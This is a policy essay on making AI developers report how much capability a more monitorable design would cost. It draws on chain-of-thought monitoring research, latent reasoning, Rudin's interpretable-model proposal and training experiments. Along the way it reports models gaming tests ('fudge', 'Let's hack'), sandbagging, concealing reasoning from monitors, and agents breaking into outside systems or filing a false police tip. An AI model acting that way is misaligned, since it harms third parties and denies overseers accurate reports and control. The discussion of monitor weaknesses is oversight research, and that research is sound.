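# Requiring AI developers to report what a more overseeable design would cost in capability

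## What the report would contain and why it is proposed

AI developers make design choices that affect how easily people can check what a system is doing. A model can write out its reasoning in ordinary language or carry it out in internal numbers, do one job or many, and stop for approval or work alone for hours. An overseeable design is a way of building or deploying an AI system that makes its behaviour easier for people or monitoring tools to check. It may score lower or be more expensive to run than a less overseeable design. Since at least 2019, researchers have proposed versions of a rule that a developer that picks the less overseeable system (the reference design) should report how a more overseeable one (the alternative design) would have performed. The difference in performance is the capability cost of the alternative.

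### Chains of thought and why people read them

Most of the current debate concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of processing layers, and a single pass allows only a limited amount of computation. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the strongest models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. They write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step. The resulting text is the model's chain of thought (CoT).

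*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought (CoT) can reveal what the model is up to. The first is necessity: a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the CoT. This is because in a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones during a pass, and it can return to an early layer only through a written token. Models mostly use these tokens the way people use language, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. The second reason is propensity: models often write out reasoning even when they do not need to. Propensity gives much weaker protection, since further training can remove it.

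A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The method works partly because a model's reasoning can state plainly what the model is about to do. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that includes the words "Let's hack". *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that wrote that it meant to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. Auditors can also learn from the text that a model failed a test because of a broken tool, or that it recognised it was being tested. In either case, the score is less informative than it seems.

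The practical value of chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring became a pressing question in 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running. This claim deserves some caution because it is the company's own judgement about a safeguard it had not switched on. The method also has undisputed limits. A CoT is an incomplete record, harmless-looking text can accompany harmful computation, and some damaging acts take very little reasoning.

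### What makes a system harder to oversee

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from what it is allowed to see, what a model is doing or intends. Three design choices affect it in different ways.

In latent reasoning, a model does more of its work where nobody can read it. A developer can build a model that feeds its internal numbers back into its layers instead of writing a token, or that runs some layers several times before it writes one. Researchers have nicknamed the result "neuralese". Davies and Bearman know of no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons this way in place of a CoT. But they describe a spectrum from architectures that need a CoT for anything beyond one pass to those that don't use one. Movement along that spectrum became a practical concern in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors.

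Monitorability depends on more than architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026), reports on two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), and how far it can control what its CoT contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without a CoT, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-written data can increase control. The team calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent. Anyone comparing two designs therefore has to separate the decline in monitorability that greater ability would have brought under any architecture from the decline due to the design choice.

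A system with a wide scope is harder to monitor, even when its reasoning is fully readable. If a system only sorts invoices, its operator can list nearly everything it should do, and an attempt to open an outside network connection stands out. A general assistant with a browser, a code editor and a mailbox could have a legitimate reason for almost any single action, so the monitor has to judge the action's purpose instead of checking it against a list.

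A person who approves every step an AI agent takes has a chance to check each one. When the agent works alone, someone has to read a long record afterwards, or a second AI model has to scan it as the agent works. The UK government's AI Security Institute raises this concern in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which says that agents now carry out long tasks with growing independence and that developers cannot guarantee their behaviour. The institute's own pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article by Winter with Cullen O'Keefe, lists what such agents did in 2026. An Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside testing environment and hacked several companies. These cases show that unsupervised agents can do harm,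 but they give little evidence about whether a more overseeable design would have prevented any of them, or how much usefulness would have been lost.

### Three disclosures that are easy to confuse

A developer could publish figures on the monitorability of the model it chose. Davies and Bearman set out five indicators for this purpose:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw CoT and the relevant details of the architecture;
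- whether a person can follow the text;
- whether the text reflects the computation that the model performed;
- what share of harmful behaviour slips past the monitor;
- how much better a monitor does with the CoT than with the model's actions alone.

A review of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 found that no company had covered all five items, though each item had been reported by at least one of them.

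Measuring the monitorability of the chosen model does not show how monitorable an alternative would have been. If the chosen model scores 3 out of 4 for legibility, another architecture might have scored 3.9 or 3.1. To address this gap, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that companies share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, covering internal prototypes as well as released products.

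The report would also state the capability cost of the alternative: how much worse it would have performed, or how much more it would have taken to make it perform as well. Redwood Research comes close to this in asking companies to publish how they plan to trade performance against monitorability, but such a plan is not a measurement of the capability cost. That measurement means little without the other two disclosures. A low capability cost is no reason to choose an alternative that monitors can read no better than the original, and nobody can judge whether a large gain in monitorability is worthwhile until they know its capability cost.

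### Two measures of capability cost

Capability cost can mean the points the alternative design loses at equal computing, or the factor by which its computing must grow to match the reference design. Let R(C) and A(C) be the scores of the reference design and the alternative when the developer uses an amount of computing C. The points lost are R(C) − A(C), and the computing factor is the smallest number k for which A(kC) is at least R(C).

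In an invented example, a reference design scores 70% on a test of software tasks. An alternative design that writes out more of its reasoning scores 64% with the same amount of computing and 70% with twice as much. The points lost are therefore 6, and the computing factor is 2.

Both figures describe the same gap, but converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the alternative improves with more computing. In the example, one doubling of computing raised the alternative's score by six points. If each doubling had added only two points, the alternative would have needed three doublings, or 8 times the computing, to close the gap. If its score had levelled off at 67%, no amount of computing would have closed the gap, and the report would have to give the points lost and state that no factor exists.

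A capability loss stated in percentage points is easy to read, but its meaning depends heavily on the test. A drop from 70% to 64% raises the failure rate from 30% to 36%, an increase of a fifth, while a drop from 96% to 90% raises it from 4% to 10%, two and a half times as high. A loss stated as a factor of extra computing is easier to convert into money or delay, which is the form in which a company's managers or a regulator would have to weigh it. Developers would still need to state whether the factor applies to training or to each answer, because they pay for extra training once but for extra computing per answer with every use.

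The disclosures on monitorability complete the example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a monitor catches 50% of planted sabotage attempts by the reference design and 80% of those by the alternative. A reader can then see that the developer could have caught thirty more attempts in every hundred by giving up six points or using twice the computing. If the monitor had caught only 52% with the alternative, the same sacrifice would have achieved almost nothing, and choosing the reference design would look sensible.

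### The case for reporting it

Outsiders cannot work out these figures because the developer runs the trials that decide between architectures, and only it knows how the rejected versions scored. Davies and Bearman point out that even the monitorability results companies publish are hard for others to reproduce, because they rest mainly on private tests and configurations. Redwood Research accepts that its version of reporting would give away some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies this. It also argues for covering prototypes early, because a company can abandon a poorly monitorable architecture more cheaply before it has invested heavily in scaling it up.

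Developers also bear all of the capability loss that comes with oversight but share the benefits with others. If a monitor stops an agent from breaking into another company's servers, much of the benefit goes to that company, though the developer also avoids scandals and learns about faults in its product. Competition makes this imbalance worse. A model that does more of its reasoning internally can deliver more performance from a smaller and cheaper system, as Hashim notes, and customers notice price and performance long before they notice monitorability.

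Developers generally do not deny that readable reasoning is valuable. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue for preserving it in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, and the industry association's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) recommends standard tests of it. Delaney and colleagues therefore treat the danger as a coordination problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable architectures, but each may drop them for fear that rivals will do so first. Davies and Bearman think shared disclosure would help because a company could see that its competitors were still accepting the same loss of capability.

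This argument fits figures on monitorability better than it fits figures on capability cost. A company can use monitorability figures to check whether its rivals have kept their side of the bargain, whereas cost figures would help it estimate how much it would gain by breaking the bargain itself. If the cost turns out to be small, publishing it would make it harder for a developer to justify giving up a good deal of monitorability for two points on a test. But publishing a large cost could make the opaque design more attractive to every competitor. Embarrassment is also an unreliable deterrent. OpenAI drew heavy scrutiny for what it disclosed about GPT-6 Astra and still released the model, from which Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation alone may not be enough.

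What else would be needed beyond the report depends on the size of the cost. Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability, compared with the benefit to society. They say the size of this tax determines whether the remedy should be voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy or international agreements. The tax also includes things such as delay and extra engineering, but capability cost is probably the largest unknown in it.

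A government needs to know the computing factor to judge whether a promise among competitors, a domestic law, a treaty or none of these is appropriate. At a factor of 1.1, for example, a company could keep the overseeable design and make up the difference elsewhere, so a promise might hold. At a factor of 3, a company that broke the promise would gain a serious advantage, and only a law binding every domestic developer would remove the temptation. That law would handicap domestic developers against foreign ones. A larger factor would give them more reason to move research abroad, which would strengthen the case for a treaty. At some point the design's drawbacks could outweigh its benefit to society, and none of the three remedies would be worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, and the true thresholds would depend on the price of computing and how close the race is.

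The proposal raises two doubts. The first is whether anyone can measure a system that the developer never built, since repeating a training run with another architecture is "incredibly expensive", as a contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* put it. The second is whether outsiders can trust the figure, since the developer has a stake in the answer and companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

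## The 2019 proposal to report the accuracy of interpretable models

The closest early version of this idea comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. It concerns models that use facts about a person or thing, such as age or past arrests, to predict an outcome, such as another arrest. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin objected to using black boxes for decisions such as those about bail or medical care. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a form that people in the field can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score that a doctor can add up.

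Rudin argued against keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it, as many researchers hoped to do. In her view, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot know when to trust it. An explanation that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. She therefore wanted organisations to seriously try to build an interpretable model, and she suggested two possible mandates.

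### A ban and a reporting duty

Under the stronger mandate, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Rudin suggests that selling a black box in that case could count as a form of false advertising. A company would struggle to charge licence fees for a rule that fits on an index card, so she proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

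The weaker mandate would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods too. Readers could then judge whether the claimed gain in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency. Organisations would also have to try interpretable methods, and Rudin expects them to do so carefully because a poor attempt would expose them to criticism.

The ban depends on a yes-or-no finding, so a company could avoid it with an accuracy advantage of half a percentage point, or lose its product if somebody found an equally good transparent model a year after launch. The reporting duty has no such threshold. A hospital could accept a two-point loss in accuracy for a model its doctors can check, while the owner of a spam filter might refuse. But an organisation would face no penalty for reporting an embarrassing figure. Rudin gave the idea a single paragraph and did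 not specify which interpretable methods the organisation must try or who would check the result.

### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will offend again. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it draws on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison, and produces scores from 1 to 10. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the calculation secret.

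*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017), which Rudin co-wrote, tested whether a transparent model could do as well. It used records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Of the 7,214 records, 6,907 were complete. The model had to predict whether a person would face a new criminal charge within two years, using 13 yes-or-no features that did not include race.

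Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules.

The team set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule had to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. CORELS discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list so far. When it finishes, it has a proof that no list in its search space scores better on the training data. On the Broward records this took about a minute. One of the resulting lists predicts a new offence for three groups and for nobody else:

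- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The team split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy varied by nearly two points from one part to another, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. Eight learning algorithms, including complicated ones such as random forests, also showed no statistically significant advantage. Even a list that used only age and prior offences did about as well.

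This is good evidence that the secret questionnaire added no accuracy in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, partly because reoffending is so hard to predict. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* summarises an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people recruited online got 62% right from short descriptions of defendants, against 65% for COMPAS. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that ProPublica had included over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, and that correcting this lowers their share from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction has little effect on the accuracy of COMPAS but makes it much less impressive, because someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would now be right 63.8% of the time. Two tools can easily have similar accuracy when both barely beat that prediction. Rudin's comparison is still stronger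 than the accuracy figures alone suggest, because the two tools also made similar proportions of false alarms and misses.

The conditions were also not quite equal, because the rule lists were trained on the county's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS in advance. COMPAS may not even be complicated. Rudin thinks its documentation describes a model that would be interpretable if Equivant published it. However, a test on clean records may overstate how accurate COMPAS is in practice. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A three-rule list requires far fewer entries, so there are far fewer chances for error.

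### The Rashomon set

Rudin had a theory of why such ties are common. Very different models often predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of those models. It contains every model f for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ, where L(f) is the error of f on the training data, f* is the best model available, and θ is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate.

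Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), connect the size of this set to the existence of simple models. They treat models as points in a space where models that predict alike lie close together. A large Rashomon set can contain whole balls of neighbouring models. If simple models are spread densely enough through the space, each ball contains at least one, which is accurate because every model in the ball is. For instance, a wiggly curve usually has a smoother curve close by. The argument fails if the simple models are too crude to approximate the complex ones, as straight lines are when risk falls steeply with age and then levels off.

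Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise enlarges the set of models that are about equally good. Whether someone reoffends, for example, depends on many things that no court record contains. When data are this noisy, complicated models that fit the training data closely do badly on new cases, so analysts use simpler kinds of model, many of which perform about equally well.

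A developer or regulator can check for this cheaply. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different kinds of algorithm on the same data. If they perform alike, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for an interpretable model is likely to pay off. The test is only a rule of thumb, but it would have given the right answer on credit data that the scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations because they did not expect an interpretable model to compete. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), show a single decision tree that matches the black boxes, with an accuracy of 72.3%. (US discrimination law raises its own question about alternative credit models, which a later section takes up.)

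Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not measure that gain.

### Where newer studies find a gap

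Researchers still disagree about how often accuracy and interpretability conflict. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says they generally move in opposite directions. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports the argument that people seldom observe it in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure.

On tabular data, the measured gaps in accuracy are mostly small, but some are real. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for the best black box and 0.900 for an interpretable additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the interpretable model misranked 10.0% of such pairs, a fifth more than the black box's 8.3%. That difference could matter in a cancer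 clinic but hardly at all in a marketing department. Johansson and colleagues, whose work on 16 drug research tasks appears in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), also found that black boxes were more accurate but that the loss from using an interpretable model was limited.

Interpretable models and black boxes both keep improving. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 tables, found that newer neural networks matched or beat boosted decision trees, long a standard black box for such data. An interpretable model that tied with boosted trees in 2019 might therefore trail the best black box now. But *XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset and equalled the black boxes on some. A reported gap will soon mislead readers unless it includes a date and the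 names of both methods.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### Half-hearted searches and secret models

A company that sells a black-box model benefits if the interpretable alternative does badly, and it can produce that result without falsifying anything. Rudin points out that adjusting the settings of one algorithm can change its accuracy more than switching to another algorithm does. Researchers who want their own method to look good already tune it carefully and neglect to tune its rivals. A company could do the same, or it could choose an old interpretable method, such as a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, for the comparison.

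A developer would also have to try several interpretable methods to learn how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods across 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the methods fell into a fairly stable order. When it was to sort cases into two classes, as in bail or lending, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would be. Methods that force a model to stay small also took significantly longer to train.

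Rudin relies on the threat of criticism to make developers search seriously for an accurate interpretable model, which works only if critics can get the data and try for themselves. The proof that CORELS supplies is a firmer safeguard, because a developer cannot then claim that a better rule list was too hard to find. But the proof covers only rule lists made from the features the developer supplied, so it would not reveal that the developer had chosen them carelessly.

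Secrecy also makes a model's errors hard to investigate. During the Californian wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin concludes that outsiders will never find out why. A reporting duty would let a company keep such a model secret and publish only the two accuracy figures, but outsiders could not verify the comparison without the model's predictions for the same cases. Outsiders could check COMPAS because ProPublica had published both the scores and what happened afterwards. Even then, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* had to use public data to work out what COMPAS calculates. A regulator could solve much of this problem by obtaining the predictions in confidence, since checking their accuracy does not require seeing inside the model.

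### From tables to language models

Images were the obvious challenge to Rudin's argument, and she answered with networks that classify by comparison. To identify a bird, such a network matches the bird's head or feathers to parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived them from. But the network learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which comparisons determined the classification but not how the network made them.

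By 2025 Rudin was describing vision and language as problems with little noise, in which very complex networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is less reason to expect that many models will do equally well and that one of them will be simple. Language is noisier, since nobody can be certain of the next word in a sentence. Still, much of what people want from a language model, such as working code, has a right answer that a better model finds more often. Her argument therefore gives little reason to expect an interpretable alternative that loses little accuracy in vision or language.

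The best direct evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect a network's parts, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, the researchers could isolate the circuit that performs a simple task. The circuit that decides whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal ability.

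These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this, but they call it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described the method as hard to scale and needing substantially more computing. The resulting models are also only partly understood. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found readable explanations for at most 20–30% of the nonzero weights that mattered most, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

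With a gap this large, Rudin's ban would forbid nothing, because no interpretable model of equal performance exists. Her reporting duty would still apply, but complying would be harder than repeating the Broward comparison, which anyone can do on a laptop. If a language model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable weight-sparse one would cost $10 billion or more, by the factors Gao and colleagues give. A developer would therefore have to compare small versions and extrapolate, which is unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better balance of capability and interpretability, but they struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The developer would also have to choose which of a general-purpose model's many abilities to measure, whereas COMPAS predicted only one outcome.

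A language model can be easier to oversee without being interpretable in Rudin's sense. If it writes out its reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning, even though the model's weights are as hard to understand as before. Experiments could measure how much capability is lost with this more modest alternative.

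## Experiments on what readable reasoning costs

A developer can get more readable reasoning from a language model by running a smaller model for longer, leaving the reasoning at full length instead of training the model to be brief, training the model to write more informative reasoning, or keeping to an architecture that has to write its reasoning down. Researchers have tested all four methods since late 2025, but few experiments measured both the capability lost and the monitorability gained.

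### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Any such comparison needs a score for monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced one, along with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell from the CoT why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
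- Outcome-property tests concern something researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score, g-mean², combines how often the monitor detects the property when it is present with how often it gives the all-clear when it is absent:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

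A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears none of the honest work. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

The reasoning doesn't have to be complete, as long as the monitor reaches the right conclusion. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can work out the missing step can still follow the chain of thought.

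Chance can easily distort the intervention scores. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and 50% once researchers add a hint pointing to it. This increase of 30 percentage points means the hint accounts for at least 60% of the wrong answers given with it, so a good monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. But if the hint had no effect, random variation would still produce an apparent increase on about half of the problems, and the monitor would be penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist.

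Guan and colleagues found that this had happened in their own work. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had stopped sandbagging on many of the problems that still counted. The researchers now use 60% of their samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor, and they report nothing if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify. Anyone comparing two designs needs a similar correction, because otherwise an alternative that misbehaves less often than the reference design could look harder to monitor for that reason alone.

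### A smaller model that reasons for longer

To see how monitorability varies with size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models to predict text, using amounts of computing that spanned a hundredfold range. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort to compare large and small models at equal capability. They measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition maths (AIME 2025) and programming problems (Codeforces).

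A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned only briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. One plausible explanation is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

To illustrate the trade with invented figures, suppose the small model has a tenth of the large one's parameters, so each token takes about a tenth as much computing.

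| Option | Reasoning tokens | Computing | Pass rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 1 | 70% | 0.45 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 2,000 | 2 | 74% | 0.52 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 20,000 | 2 | 70% | 0.68 |

A developer that planned to run the large model briefly can switch to the small one and keep the same pass rate by using twice the computing, which is a computing factor of 2. If it instead used the extra computing to let the large model think for longer, the pass rate would rise to 74%, four points above the small model's. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" in one place for the extra computing and in another for the lost capability, so readers would not know which one a developer meant if it reported a tax without naming its baseline.

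In its announcement, OpenAI describes the capability loss as small but gives no figure. The company trained each model only once, so chance may explain why the medium-sized model fell well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff could differ on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also didn't count waiting time. In the example, the small model writes twenty times as many tokens, so even if it writes each one five times as fast, the user waits four times as long.

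The trade works only when the large model is running at low effort, which is a more serious limitation for a reporting duty. At full effort, the large model may solve problems that no smaller model can solve however long it reasons, and then there is no computing factor to report. Leading developers compete hardest over those problems.

Still, this alternative avoids a main objection to the reporting proposal, because the developer often already has the smaller model. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, to reach similar performance. Luna would use less computing overall if each of its tokens took less than about 56% as much computing as one of Sol's. To complete the comparison, OpenAI would have to publish the actual ratio of computing per token and both models' monitorability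 at the matched level of performance.

The developer can also make the large model easier to monitor after it has answered. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote before replying. This helped most when the original reasoning had been short. The new reasoning revealed more than the replies, which suggests that models were less forthcoming with users than in their CoT. The results are preliminary, but the method requires extra computing only for the answers someone wants to examine. A fair comparison would therefore use follow-up questions with both designs, which might narrow the gap between them.

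### Why models become harder to monitor

OpenAI found in 2025 that most leading models were reasonably monitorable, and that two of its largest reinforcement learning runs had not materially changed that. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives a worse outlook, reporting that some of the decline in monitorability the AI Security Institute has seen in its tests was faster than the institute had expected.

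In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers look for the causes. They use two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability (a model's control over what it writes in its CoT). Some architecture changes raise no-CoT capability, and so does better text prediction. The researchers measure text prediction by the perplexity of the base model, which is the model after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better prediction. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

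draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with higher no-CoT capability. The post calls on every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time without a CoT. Such a curve would help to separate the effect of a design from the effect of general ability. Suppose that ordinary models with a perplexity of 6 can manage three-minute tasks without a CoT, while a new architecture with the same perplexity manages nine-minute tasks. The extra six minutes would probably be due to the architecture. (These figures are invented.)

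No-CoT capability is an imperfect proxy because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. A high score therefore shows that a CoT could become uninformative. Measuring the share of behaviour that a monitor misses shows whether it has.

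The standard test of controllability is also indirect. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* combined over 13,000 ordinary test problems with instructions about the CoT, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. Thirteen models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it. This is encouraging, but a model's ability to avoid capital letters may be a poor guide to its ability to conceal a plan.

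Length complicates these scores because a model that writes less has fewer chances to break an instruction. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason briefly, its median CoT on one set of questions shrank from 681 tokens to 230, and its compliance rose from 3.2% to 9.1%. After they adjusted for length, compliance was 6.1%, so about half of the apparent increase in control came from the shorter text. Developers would have to make the same adjustment when comparing designs that reason at different lengths.

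Studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects controllability. In the earlier study, OpenAI found that the controllability of a model with 7 billion parameters fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths, whereas Pachocki and colleagues found that such training can increase it. Both can be right, since the effect may depend on the model and the tasks. But a developer cannot assume that an alternative training recipe will change controllability in the same direction as it did for another developer. Tests can also be developed too late. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its CoT better than any current model does, and nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist.

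### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly, with an extra stage of training. For each question, the model writes several CoTs, each followed by an answer. The training program calculates how likely the model is to give an answer after the CoT that produced it, and how likely it is on average across all the CoTs for that question. For CoT number i, the reward is

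log p(answerᵢ | CoTᵢ) − log [average over k of p(answerᵢ | CoTₖ)],

divided by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT but only 0.2 on average, the reward before that division is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.8 after every CoT, the reward is 0, because reading this one reveals nothing about the answer.

The training concentrates on the least informative CoTs. It also penalizes changes in how the model gets from a given CoT to an answer, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words private meanings. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy or fool a particular one.

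The experiment closest to what a developer would have to report involves compression, which means training a model to reason in fewer tokens so that it costs less to run. Anwar and colleagues compressed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They then applied their own training to both the compressed and uncompressed models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

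| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Compressed | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Compressed, then trained for monitorability | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |
| Original, then trained for monitorability | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |

Here the compressed model is the reference design, and the version with extra training is the alternative. On the questions used for the controllability test, the alternative's median CoT was about 35% longer, at 311 tokens compared with 230. The alternative was at least as accurate on every test, and it regained 56% of the monitorability that compression had removed on GPQA-Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. An AI judge scored monitorability by rating how complete and readable each CoT was, and two other judges also gave the alternative higher scores on GPQA-Diamond.

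The compressed model compares even worse with the original, which used about three times as many tokens but was six points more accurate on GPQA-Diamond and nineteen points more accurate on AIME. In this case the more readable design was also more capable, and giving it up saved the developer only computing.

When the researchers started from the original model, they found no clear loss of accuracy. The drop of 0.8 points on GPQA-Diamond is between one and two of its 198 questions, and the gain on AIME is fewer than two of 60 problems. However, the training lengthened the average CoT on GPQA-Diamond by 62%, from 71 sentences to 115. A gentler version of the training lengthened it by only 14%.

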